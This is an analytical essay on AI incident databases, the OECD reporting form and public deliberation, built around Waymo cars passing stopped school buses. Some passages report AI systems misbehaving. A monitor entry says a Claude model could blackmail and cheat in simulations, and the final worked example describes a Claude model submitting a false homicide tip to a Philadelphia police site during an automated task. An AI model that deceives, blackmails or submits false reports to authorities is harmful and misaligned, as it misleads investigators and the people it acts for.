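# Public incident reporting and open datasets as a basis for public deliberation about AI

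## What incident reports and open data are, and what deliberation needs from them

An AI incident report describes an event in which an artificial intelligence system contributed to harm or came close to doing so. Companies, users, victims and bystanders may all write reports, which may go to a regulator, a private database or the public. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) mentions several practical uses, including preventing repeat incidents and estimating risks for insurers. Reports can also inform public deliberation. People who have to judge whether a driverless taxi belongs on their street need evidence that all sides can examine, and Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that debates about advanced AI have often lacked such evidence. They also need open data on where AI systems operate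 and what they do, because a list of failures tells them little unless they know how much people use the systems.

### One school bus

On 22 September 2025, a driverless taxi belonging to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, approached a school bus from a side street in Atlanta, Georgia. The bus had stopped to let children off, with its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended, which meant other traffic had to wait. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus and down its whole left side, passing near the children. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists no crashes or injuries.

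An *AI incident*, in the narrow sense, is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction contributed to harm. By that definition, Atlanta was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. A *hazard* is a circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident. The hazard here was a software flaw present in some 3,000 cars, whether or not they encountered a school bus. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the driving software includes features that keep the car from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. After a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts the movements of other road users, it sometimes classified a correctly waiting car as an obstruction to the school bus and set it moving again.

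A *record* is one entry in a database, with its fields, its sources and any later corrections. It differs from a report because several reports may describe one event. For example, *Incident 1300* in the AI Incident Database combines three news stories about Waymo cars and school buses in Texas into a single record. A *register* is a public list of AI systems in use, whether or not anything has gone wrong. A city with a register would have listed the driverless taxis and their operator before any incident occurred. An *open dataset* is data that anyone may read, download and reuse in machine-readable form. NHTSA's published documents on Waymo don't meet this standard, because a parent can read the letters and forms but would have to build her own table to sort the events by date or software version.

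### Two definitions and what each leaves out

The AI Incident Database is a public collection built mostly from news reports. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident broadly, as an "alleged harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. An allegation is enough because the editors record what sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true. *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (AI Incident Database, 2026), a set of slides from a workshop talk, rejects "accident" and "failure" as alternatives to "incident" because they leave out intentional harm, and "hazard" because it does not name an event. The database has a separate category, the *issue*, for dangers that have not yet produced an event.

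The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, distinguishes AI incidents from hazards by whether harm has happened. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm: injury or damage to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. Anything that "could plausibly lead" to such harm is a hazard, including a near miss. This definition of a hazard is broader than the ordinary one because it covers events as well as standing circumstances.

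| What happened | AI Incident Database | OECD definition |
|---|---|---|
| The flaw sits in Waymo's software before any car meets a bus | Issue | Hazard |
| A car passes a stopped bus and hurts nobody | Incident, if it counts as near harm | Hazard |
| A car strikes and injures a child | Incident | Incident |

Under a strict realised-harm rule, the public could lose the information in the middle row. Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus behaviour, so a city councillor who asked in December 2025 how many incidents the problem had caused would have been told zero (unless somebody stretched "harm to communities" to cover it) and would have had nothing to put on the agenda. Under the wide rule, the councillor would have found a record of at least 19 illegal passes in Texas. A realised-harm rule would probably exclude other kinds of cases too. In an early labelled sample of 100 records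 in the AI Incident Database, 41 involved harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear, so the rule would have removed at least 15 and possibly more than half.

The duty to report can depend on the same distinction. In January 2026, in a case separate from the bus flaw, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The company told the regulator the same day and filed a compulsory report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The regulator learned about the Atlanta incident from the media, and the opening document of that investigation lists zero reports from the manufacturer.

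There is still a case for the narrow rule, because harm that has happened is easier to verify and "near" can be interpreted very broadly. Atherton and McGregor try to limit near harm by requiring that something independent of the system prevented the harm, so a robot that detects its own erratic movement and shuts down usually does not qualify. This test is hard to apply to the school bus events. Waymo maintains that the sensors for detecting pedestrians worked fully while its cars drove past. An event fails the test if the children were safe because the car would have braked for them, but passes if they were safe because none of them happened to step out, and video of the car going by cannot show which is true. The editors did include the Texas events, and the public page lists school children among those the system allegedly "harmed", although the underlying field also covers people who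 were nearly harmed. A hurried reader could easily conclude that a child was hurt.

Nor does a strict definition on paper guarantee strict labels in the data. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers news stories, and OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that language models sort them into incidents and hazards, with each event taking the commonest label among its articles. The entry that covers Atlanta, OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Community Disruption and Safety Incidents in the US* (2025), bears the label "AI incident" and the harm type "physical (injury)", against the OECD's own rule on near misses. It also merges the bus with complaints from San Francisco residents about robotaxi noise at night. The monitor's OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi AI Failures Lead to Safety Incidents and Regulatory Scrutiny in the US* (2025)|

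 entry on the Texas events is no steadier: a man found hiding in the boot of a Waymo car is an incident in the labels of several articles and a hazard in the label of another.

Incidents are also hard to count. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists as unsolved the question of whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The AI Incident Database has one record for Texas, while the school district in Austin counted 19 passes and Waymo's recall report counts 12 traffic citations. These figures could all be correct, but anyone who quotes one has to know what was counted.

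### Deliberation, and three things it is not

Deliberation means that people exchange reasons over shared evidence before reaching a judgment. For example, parents, bus drivers and regular taxi passengers in Austin could spend a weekend with the video, the counts and Waymo's engineers, and then recommend whether the cars should stay off the road during the school run. One of them might change her mind because of a fact she had not known. Such deliberation becomes a form of oversight when an authority or company has to respond to the recommendation.

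Voting adds up existing preferences without requiring anyone to explain them. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, point out that a weakness of voting is that the majority may not recognise a threat to an interest everybody shares when the threat falls on a small group. For example, most adults never ride a school bus, so they may overlook a danger to the children who do. In consultation, the decision-making body asks others for their views but sets the question and makes the decision itself. Waymo could consult parents about the wording of a safety notice without asking them whether the cars should run at 8 a.m.

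Contestation is a challenge to a decision already made, through a court, an ombudsman or public pressure. For example, Austin ISD's lawyers demanded in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that Waymo stop running its cars for about four hours each morning and four each afternoon. Waymo refused. A school district police official told FOX 7 Austin that the company "disagreed with our risk assessment" (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*).

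Cohen and Suzor think deliberation needs contestation beside it, because whoever organises a discussion can choose the participants and narrow the agenda, and an apparent consensus may hide the people it left out. One of their conditions for effective contestation is access to independent information. Deliberation needs that too, and arguably needs more. The lawyers in Austin needed evidence for their own side, whereas people deliberating need the facts that would count against what they currently believe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives an example in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin passed a stopped school bus, and so did five other vehicles.

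### From the event to the reply

A public answer to an event comes at the end of a chain that runs from event to report, record, pattern, discussion, decision, and reply. The first link, from event to report, breaks easily, as it did in Austin. The district's bus drivers had reported nothing, and although cameras on the buses had filmed the violations, the district reviewed the footage only after the Atlanta case. Without a report, knowledge of an event stays with whoever saw it or stored the video. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk fields systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely adopted equivalent.

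When a report is never turned into a proper record, later disputes lack the facts needed to settle them. The district complained that five violations had occurred after Waymo's 5 November letter about a software fix, and concluded that the fix did not work. But according to Waymo's recall report, the rollout ran from 5 to 17 November, so some of the five cars may still have been running the old version. A record of the software version each car was running at the time of its violation would have settled this.

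Someone then has to combine the records. A viewer could mistake one video from Atlanta for a single bad turn, but not 19 from Austin. *Aggregation* means comparing many reports about one system to find what no single report shows. Where nobody does it, each complainant has only an anecdote to present to the company.

The people who are to discuss the pattern also need access to it. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026 into whether the fix had been adequate, because most of the violations had come after Waymo said it was complete. The regulator's summary marks the total number of violations as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so the public can discuss whether the fix failed but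 not how large the failure was.

Public deliberation needs a decision-maker who has to take up its recommendations and tell participants whether their reasons were weighed. Waymo's safety board reviewed the rates at which human drivers improperly pass school buses before it decided on a recall. The recall report mentions those rates but does not give them, although a parent would need them to test the company's view of the risk.

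### Five questions for every system

Reporting systems and open datasets differ in where this chain holds, and five questions bring the differences out.

A reporting channel open only to companies collects what companies notice and either choose or are required to report. A channel open to everyone could have accepted reports from the Austin bus drivers, but someone would have to sort through duplicates and mistakes.

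Incident records need a field for human involvement. On 12 January the Waymo car stopped for the bus, and its software prompted a remote worker in Michigan to check whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove on. Without that field, the record would make this look like a pure software failure, and people would discuss the wrong remedy.

*What can the public see and download?* Hoefer observes that a candid report can help prevent the next failure, but it can also help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Publishing reports in full may therefore make them less frank, so whoever runs a reporting system has to decide how much detail to give to whom.

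A count becomes a rate only when divided by a *denominator*, the amount of use that produced it. The Austin district calculated 1.5 violations a week. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week, but that covers the whole operation, so dividing the Austin figure by it would not give a meaningful rate. The useful denominator would be the number of times a Waymo car in Austin met a stopped school bus, with the same figure for human drivers for comparison.

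The school district's letter gave Waymo until the close of business that day to confirm that it would suspend the service, and the company declined. Four days later, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had suspended the service or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). NHTSA formally demanded information on 3 December, with a deadline of 20 January 2026. The answers were due to the regulator, and the parents had no deadline they could enforce.

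## The AI Incident Database: a public record built from news

The Texas school-bus record is in the AI Incident Database, which is modeled on aviation's accident reporting. Flying has become much safer over the decades, partly because investigators publish what went wrong in each accident and the whole industry can read it. Sean McGregor, a machine-learning safety researcher, wanted AI developers to have something similar. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) presented the database, which already held more than 1,000 reports. The non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative now runs it. The database's two incident editors, McGregor and Daniel Atherton, work from what other people have published, whereas aviation has specialist teams that investigate each accident.

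The database held 874 incidents on 13 January 2025, according to *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), and 1,597 by 27 July 2026, according to Chincholikar and Chawla's *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (2026). That is an increase of about 39 incidents a month, a rate that depends on how fast the editors work as well as on how often AI does harm. In September 2026 the database's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed as new the case of a Kansas police lieutenant who used licence-plate cameras to follow his estranged wife, although the television station's story about him dates from October 2022. A California case involving the same brand of camera was added within days of the Kansas one, so an editor had probably searched for similar cases.

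### From a news story to a record

Anyone can submit a report through a web form, anonymously if they like. Submitters enter the address of a published source, its full text, its author and the relevant dates. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, which is more than half of the July 2026 total. It credits anonymous submitters with 156 and a former data editor, Khoa Lam, with 93. The incidents the public can find therefore depend a good deal on what one editor reads and searches for.

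Atherton and McGregor set out five questions that editors ask of each submission:

- Did a specific event take place?
- Can they identify an AI system?
- Did that system help to cause the harm?
- Did somebody suffer harm, or come credibly close to it?
- Does at least one source support the essentials?

To judge cause, editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a company collects employee data to train an AI and leaks it through careless access controls, the event does not qualify, because the AI had no part in the leak. Editors also exclude an outage that locks thousands of people out of a chatbot, unless it causes someone serious harm.

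The editors then write a title and a description of about 500 characters, using words such as "allegedly" until a company admits the event or a court or regulator makes a finding. They check the finished record only against its sources.

In Incident 1695, one of the September 2026 entries, an AI scribe (software that transcribes medical appointments) reportedly wrote into an Australian patient's record that she used psychedelic mushrooms. The report attached to this incident is a story by the broadcaster ABC. If the patient sued or a regulator opened an inquiry, the editors would attach the new documents to Incident 1695 rather than create a new incident. If the same scribe falsely recorded drug use for another patient in much the same way, the editors could record a *variant*, a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm.

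McGregor gave two main reasons for collecting several reports on one incident. People often disagree about how to describe an event fairly, so readers should see more than one account, and more text gives the search function more words to match. He left incidents untitled at first because he doubted that companies and non-profits would agree on titles. The editors now write the titles, so they have to judge how to describe each incident. Matching new reports to existing incidents gets harder as the collection grows. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) proposes software that would suggest likely matches to the editors.

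Each incident has four fields: the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed or nearly harmed parties, and the implicated systems. The names come from one shared list, so a reader can open the page for Waymo and see every incident in which it appears. The total on such a page can change without a new incident when editors merge two entries for the same organisation. The editors apply "deployer" to anyone who intentionally used the system, including attackers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which hackers exploited an AI system belonging to Meta and the database lists the hackers as deployers alongside the company.

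Anyone can download the complete database as a dated snapshot, under a Creative Commons licence that permits reuse, so it counts as an open dataset. A parent could sort its events by date in a few minutes, but the database has no field for the software version.

### Several sets of labels, and two neighbouring projects

Comparing incidents requires a *taxonomy*, a fixed set of categories for labelling records. Sidhu and colleagues explain that the database hosts several because McGregor assumed that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. The taxonomies also cover different aspects of an incident. Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) covers why a system failed. Labellers enter the system's purpose, its technology and the technical fault, and mark each label as "known" or "potential". A taxonomy from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre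 at Georgetown University, covers harm, and separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. Two taxonomies from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) cover causes and types of risk.

A group deliberating about AI in clinics might want to use both GMF, to discuss why software like the Australian scribe invents facts, and the CSET taxonomy, to discuss whether a false note in a medical file is already a loss.

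No taxonomy covers the whole database. Chincholikar and Chawla needed severity ratings for 307 incidents but could take only 40 from the CSET labels, so they rated the other 267 themselves. A reader who filters the database by a CSET category sees only labelled incidents and could easily mistake them for all the incidents in the database that fit that category.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses automated analysis to relabel the database's records by type of risk and severity of harm, according to *AI Harmonics* (2025). In March 2026 the tracker listed 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports, figures that *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reproduces. The tracker adds no incidents of its own, so it also lacks any that the database missed.

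The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository is a separate collection that also takes submissions from the public and relies mainly on the press. Its definition of an incident requires that the event "becomes public", which makes the limits of the method explicit. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), a study of how organisations respond to AI failures, used 1,478 entries from AIAAIC, 1,200 from the AI Incident Database and 7,027 from the OECD's automated news monitor. The same event can appear in all three, so adding these numbers together could count some events more than once.

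### What the record shows about responsibility

The most thorough study of the database is Richards, Benn and Zilka's *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). They downloaded the database on 10 March 2025, when it held 962 incidents and 4,743 reports. They first sorted every incident by who had suffered harm and by whether the record named a developer and a deployer. Then they read all 638 reports attached to the 48 incidents in which editors had tagged at least one report as a "response". Finally, they grouped similar incidents and compared those that had drawn a response with those that had not.

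Richards and colleagues conclude that the database does not achieve McGregor's original aim, because news stories rarely say enough about a system's design for another developer to avoid the same mistake. In one incident, a hospital's sepsis-prediction algorithm made far more errors than its developer had advertised, and a spokesperson replied that customers could adjust the model. An engineer elsewhere can't tell from this exchange whether the model or the hospital's settings were at fault. Richards and colleagues mention an exception, the first death of a pedestrian in a crash with an autonomous vehicle. A 2022 study identified 24 separate sources of risk from that crash, but public investigators had published the details. Similarly, the explanation of the August software release in the Waymo case comes from a recall report that the company filed with its regulator.

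The database's editors had hoped that companies would supply the missing detail, and began tagging responses in 2023. They defined a response as a public, official acknowledgement from an organisation that allegedly developed or deployed the system. Richards and colleagues found that five of the 163 reports with the tag met this definition. These included a Microsoft blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release, and a "field incident report" from the maker of a security robot that had hit a toddler in a shopping centre. The companies promised to learn from the events but did not explain what they had learned. No company appeared to have submitted any of the 163 reports directly to the database, and no rule requires companies to do so.

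Richards and colleagues found the remaining 158 more instructive. These were mostly statements that journalists or regulators had extracted from companies, or reactions from victims, campaigners and legislators. The same organisation had developed and deployed the system in almost 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Incidents with no developer or deployer named in the record, most of which involved deepfakes, made up 9.4% of the database but 29% of incidents with responses. Richards and colleagues conclude that a response is no more likely when there is somebody identifiable to blame.

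That conclusion is slightly stronger than the data support, since they cover only 48 incidents. The tag also counts other people's protests along with companies' answers, so a high share of "responses" may only mean that many people complained. The figures are better evidence of where the public demanded an answer than of who gave one.

News coverage can preserve much of such a demand, as a case from Westfield, New Jersey, shows. In October 2023 a high school there learned that AI-generated fake nude images of its female students had circulated over the summer. The reports attached to the incident start with one parent's letter to the others, then cover the school's promise to educate students and a police investigation that never recovered the images. One of the students, aged 14, started a charity and went to Washington with her mother to meet lawmakers. New Jersey committed to drafting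 new criminal law, and two members of Congress reintroduced a bill on intimate deepfakes. Someone preparing a public meeting on the subject could use this record to work out what people had asked for, whom they had asked, and what they got.

The record can also show what a debate has overlooked. Richards and colleagues observe that people debating deepfakes focused on punishing whoever made the images and largely ignored the social media companies whose services let users share them without a traceable source.

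The paper also suggests that the response to an incident may depend on who is harmed. Microsoft wrote a blog post when Tay offended users, but opened an official inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation. The paper calls this evidence tentative, and the two cases could differ for many other reasons. It reports only one response to incidents involving systems that governments used on the public, which concerned new rules for facial recognition in Detroit after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

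### What companies tell their investors

The weaknesses of a news archive would matter less if companies reported AI incidents fully elsewhere. For companies listed on US stock markets, an obvious place to look is their filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission. These filings must disclose *material* risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would consider important.

Chincholikar and Chawla checked whether incidents in the database appeared in those filings. The July 2026 snapshot contained 1,597 incidents, of which 1,389 dated from 2019 or later. The researchers could match 307 of those 1,389 to 21 listed companies, with Alphabet, Meta, Tesla and Microsoft accounting for 238. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports over the following twelve months and recorded the most specific passage they found.

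| Most specific passage in the filings | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 |
| Only a lawsuit, investigation or similar consequence of it | 3 |
| A general warning about the same technology or kind of harm | 278 |
| Nothing related | 22 |

Even the general warnings were often only loosely relevant, and only 84 of the 278 matched both the technology and the harm in the incident. The researchers later judged that one of the three legal cases described the incident well enough to belong in the top row, which would make the count there five. To test their search method, they read every relevant filing for 40 of the apparently undisclosed incidents and found nothing they had missed.

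Most of the incidents that appeared in filings had cost money or led to legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes, and General Motors reported $478 million for restructuring Cruise, its driverless-car subsidiary. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or harmful content could be identified in a filing, nor could any of the 57 involving errors by generative AI.

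The companies did not necessarily break the law. The United States had no general duty to report AI incidents during these years, and an event can be serious for the person it happens to without mattering to a shareholder in Alphabet. Allmendinger and colleagues found the same divide in a larger sample, which combined the AI Incident Database with AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. For 1,901 incidents with company filings from both before and after the event, they checked only whether the filings mentioned that type of risk at all, and found that half did not. The filings mentioned the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. Companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

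For most of these events, a citizen who relied on securities filings would have nothing specific to discuss, so the news-based record is a useful addition. But both studies start from incidents the press had already found and don't show how many others the companies know about.

### How far news selection undermines the record

The database can contain only what the news covers, and newsrooms don't choose harms at random. Atherton and McGregor themselves expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies, spectacular events and stories in English, and to miss harms inside private organisations or during ordinary administration. A family that loses a benefit because of a faulty risk score may never learn that software was involved, let alone interest a reporter in the case.

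Slow harms are especially likely to be missing from the record. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children from the same three collections, notes that growing emotional dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone could report. Every case in the study came through a journalist, a litigant, a regulator or a platform, and none contained a child's own account.

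Trends in the number of reported incidents are no more reliable than the totals. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes how public interest in AI first inflates the number of reports, and how the count is then pushed down as the systems become routine and individual failures stop being news. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), including McGregor, warn in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count mixes how readily people report incidents, how much the systems are used and how often each use causes harm.

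They also show how much the count depends on the unit. They searched the database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. For 2024 they found two matching records, each about one person. For 2025 they found twelve, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 conversations. Six of the twelve concerned individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composites, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The composites presumably explain most of the range. A speaker at a public hearing could cite the same database to say that the problem had grown sixfold, counting records, or at least five-thousandfold, counting conversations.

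Mengesha and colleagues therefore treat the recorded cases as a lower bound. They reason that the true harm can't be smaller than what has already been documented. This is a sensible use of incomplete data, but the database records allegations, so the bound holds only to the extent that the allegations are true.

Richards and colleagues accept that the sample is biased but reply that one can still learn by comparing the documented incidents with each other. For arguments about responsibility, this seems right. People deciding whether a school, a platform or an app developer should be held responsible for a deepfake need a few cases detailed enough to test their principles, and it matters less whether those cases are typical. Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool to Raise Awareness*, tried something similar with undergraduates on a machine-learning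 course. Each student read ten summaries, chose the incident that most caught their attention, and noted who was partly responsible, who might have suffered harm and how the matter ended. According to Richards and colleagues, the exercise improved the students' understanding of AI harms and made the subject feel more urgent to them. However, a sense of urgency doesn't necessarily improve judgement, and students who pick the most striking of ten news stories repeat the selection that newsrooms have already made.

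The reply is much weaker when the question is what to discuss. Richards and colleagues suggest that silence can also be informative, as when a wrongful arrest draws no official response. But a reader can notice that silence only if the press reported the arrest, because otherwise the database has no entry for it. A citizens' panel that drew its agenda from the database would probably spend a long time on Tesla crashes and celebrity deepfakes, and might never discuss the benefit office.

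Direct reports from the people affected would help, but the submission form asks for a link to a published source. Editors will accept a firsthand social media post when it is the only direct evidence, so the Australian patient's case could have entered the database without ABC's coverage, but she would first have had to post publicly about her medical record.

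## The OECD reporting form: what a record should contain

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which holds the two entries on Waymo's robotaxis, depends on the press as much as the AI Incident Database does. Its software collects stories in real time from outlets the OECD considers reputable based on their web traffic. In 2025 the OECD proposed a standard form that anyone could fill in without waiting for press coverage. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) describes the form's 29 fields as a "global benchmark" for reporting across countries and industries.

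OECD's *Anthropic Finds Claude AI Can Engage in Deceptive and Harmful Behaviors* (2026), a monitor entry from April 2026, is an example of what automated collection produces. It reports that Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, found internal states resembling emotions in one model, and that these could lead the model to blackmail and cheat in simulations. The entry has a summary marked as AI-generated and a paragraph on why the monitor labelled the story an incident or hazard. That paragraph is useful because readers who disagree with the label can dispute the reasoning. But the story is about a laboratory finding and, according to the summary, no real-world harm occurred, so there is no victim or place to record.

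Perset and colleagues planned to open the monitor to outside submissions and to tag its news stories with the form's categories. There is some evidence that reports from people would add a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of the cases.

### How 88 candidate fields became 29

Perset and colleagues took their candidate criteria from four existing systems: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, its incidents monitor, and the AI Incident Database. The counts in their annex add up to 168 criteria, but the paper works from a list of 88, so they had presumably already merged many duplicates.

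They then kept ten fields, including the country, the sector and the groups affected, because these appeared in at least three of the four systems. They kept another 19, such as who is submitting the report and how large the harm was, because they considered this information essential and the first ten did not cover it.

| Group | Candidates | Kept | Purpose of the fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident metadata | 14 | 9 | Identify the event, the system, the organisations behind it and the person reporting |
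| Harm details | 17 | 4 | Describe the kind and amount of harm, and any misuse of the system |
| People and planet | 10 | 3 | Name the groups affected and the rights or principles at stake |
| Economic context | 11 | 4 | Place the system in an industry and show how widely it is in use |
| Data and input | 10 | 1 | Note whether training data played a part |
| AI model | 15 | 3 | Note whether the model, or several systems together, played a part, and on what licence |
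| Task and output | 5 | 2 | Describe what the system does and how far it acts without a human |
| Other information | 6 | 3 | Describe action taken and how to reproduce the event |

The technical groups shrank most, from 25 candidates on data and models to four fields. This makes sense for a form open to everyone, since someone refused a loan by a bank's software can't describe the software's training data. But engineers elsewhere may learn as little from a completed form as from a news story. Perset and colleagues accept that authorities may want to put extra questions about causes and remedies to "specific actors with privileged access", which would include the developers.

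Seven of the 29 fields are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system is related to it (for example as direct cause, as contributing factor or through human error)
- details of the submitter
- supporting material
- severity
- type of harm

The severity scale has five levels, in ascending order: hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident and disaster. An event like the Atlanta school bus case could therefore be recorded as a hazard. The scale also suits harms other than injury better than the monitor's severity label, which mostly concerns physical harm.

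More surprisingly, the date, the country, the name of the AI system and the organisation that developed or deployed it are all optional. This helps the loan applicant, who may know that software turned her down but not whose software it was. She wouldn't need a newspaper story either, because supporting material can be free text as well as a link or a file. But nobody can combine reports about one system if the reports don't name it, and combining reports is a large part of what a common form is for. An authority that adopts the form may make more fields mandatory, and the system's name would be a good one to start with, with "unknown" as a permitted answer.

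The selection method also had no way to identify a missing kind of information if none of the four existing systems had ever needed it. Both routes onto the form started from the same 88 candidates, all of which came from those systems. The OECD built its classification scheme for policymakers, and its recall portal publishes notices from government authorities.

The form has no legal force. Perset and colleagues encourage national authorities to test it alongside their own reporting rules, which it is meant to complement. They expect countries to use it differently and suggest that these differences would show how perceptions of incidents vary.

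### Four forms side by side

Three other proposals also address what an incident report should contain. The European Commission has published templates for the serious incidents that companies must report under the EU AI Act. In 2025, CSET, the Georgetown research centre whose harm labels appear in the AI Incident Database, set out components for a mandatory reporting system. In July 2026, Sidhu and colleagues compared these two with the OECD's form and then wrote their own template.

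| | OECD | European Commission | CSET | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events covered | Hazards and incidents | Serious incidents | Incidents and near misses | No threshold set |
| System | Name and version (optional), licence, autonomy | EU database number, serial or batch number, software version | Technical documents from the developer | Name, version and intended use (mandatory), actual use, safeguards |
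| Cause | Detailed categories from the start | What went wrong and the likely cause, with the root cause left to a final report | Detailed categories from the start | Suspected factors, with "unknown" allowed |
| Harm | Type, severity and a wide range of affected groups | Type and severity, mainly for users | Also how often it occurs, whether anyone can remedy it, and whether people had a choice | Type, with separate counts of users and non-users |

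The Commission's column needs some caution because the Commission has two templates, one for high-risk systems and one for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Sidhu and colleagues cite the second, but serial numbers and firmware versions seem more likely to come from the first.

Sidhu and colleagues trace the differences to a lack of agreement about what a report is for. Investigators who must work out the cause from the report alone need the kind of technical documents that CSET proposes. A report that only alerts a regulator can be much shorter, because the regulator will ask for the rest. To find patterns, analysts need the same few facts about every system, in the same format. Public deliberation would be another purpose with its own requirements, but none of the four forms is designed around it.

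The OECD form has one date field, for the first known occurrence, so a reader can't tell how long the operator took to notice a problem. The Commission's template adds the date of detection and an end date but doesn't formally define them. The end date could be when engineers fixed the system or when the harm stopped, and for a false entry in a medical record those could be years apart. Sidhu and colleagues define the end as the system's return to normal functioning, which is clear but doesn't account for harm to the patient that continues after the system is fixed.

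The template follows five principles. Reports should be *iterative*, so the reporter marks each version as initial, follow-up or final, and the receiving body assigns a number that links the versions. They should be *pragmatic*, so the first version contains only what a reporter can reasonably provide. They should be *epistemically transparent*, so reporters mark each entry as known, estimated or unknown. Questions should be *unambiguous*. For example, a question about the "likely cause" should list factors to consider, such as data, model, context of use or governance. Reports should also be *analysable*, so that a computer can read the exported file and researchers can add their own labels.

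The third principle is probably the most valuable for public discussion. An empty box in a record could mean that the reporter didn't know the answer, that she forgot to fill it in, or that the question didn't apply. If she marks it "unknown", people at a hearing can see that the question is unanswered and put it to the company. If she marks a figure "estimated", they know not to rely on its exact value.

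But the template does not apply the principle consistently. It offers the three options for dates, numbers of people and economic damage, but not for the model's name and version, which are mandatory. The reporter's surname is also mandatory. The loan applicant can type "unknown" for the model version, but a form that treats the version as basic information will probably put her off. The form suits a company's safety team much better. Sidhu and colleagues themselves note that there is little work on helping people with limited technical knowledge to report.

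### A worked example: the false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, submitted a false tip through PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about unsolved killings. It claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the model was making up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carrying them out. Its instructions barred it from logging in, creating accounts, buying things, entering personal data or submitting "anything destructive", but did not rule out filling in forms.

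The tip ended up in spam and never reached the police centre that vets such information, as KSL News' *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* reported. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. On 9 October the police issued a statement, which CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* covered, and Anthropic published a report on this and other unintended actions by its models.

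This best fits the OECD's definition of a hazard, since a false lead could plausibly have harmed someone but apparently did not. The editors of the AI Incident Database could accept it as a near-harm event, because the spam filter that stopped the tip was not part of Claude.

The table below combines fields from the OECD form and from the template by Sidhu and colleagues. The middle column uses their three markings.

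| Field | From public sources | What remains, and who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 18 July 2026, 11:27 p.m. (known) | Nothing |
| Detection date | 28 September 2026 (known) | Nothing |
| End date | Soon after detection, when Anthropic stopped the testing process (estimated) | Exact date: Anthropic |
| System | Claude Haiku 4.5 (known) | Configuration of the test software: Anthropic |
| Actual use | Inventing and performing tasks on random web pages (known) | Complete log of the session: Anthropic |
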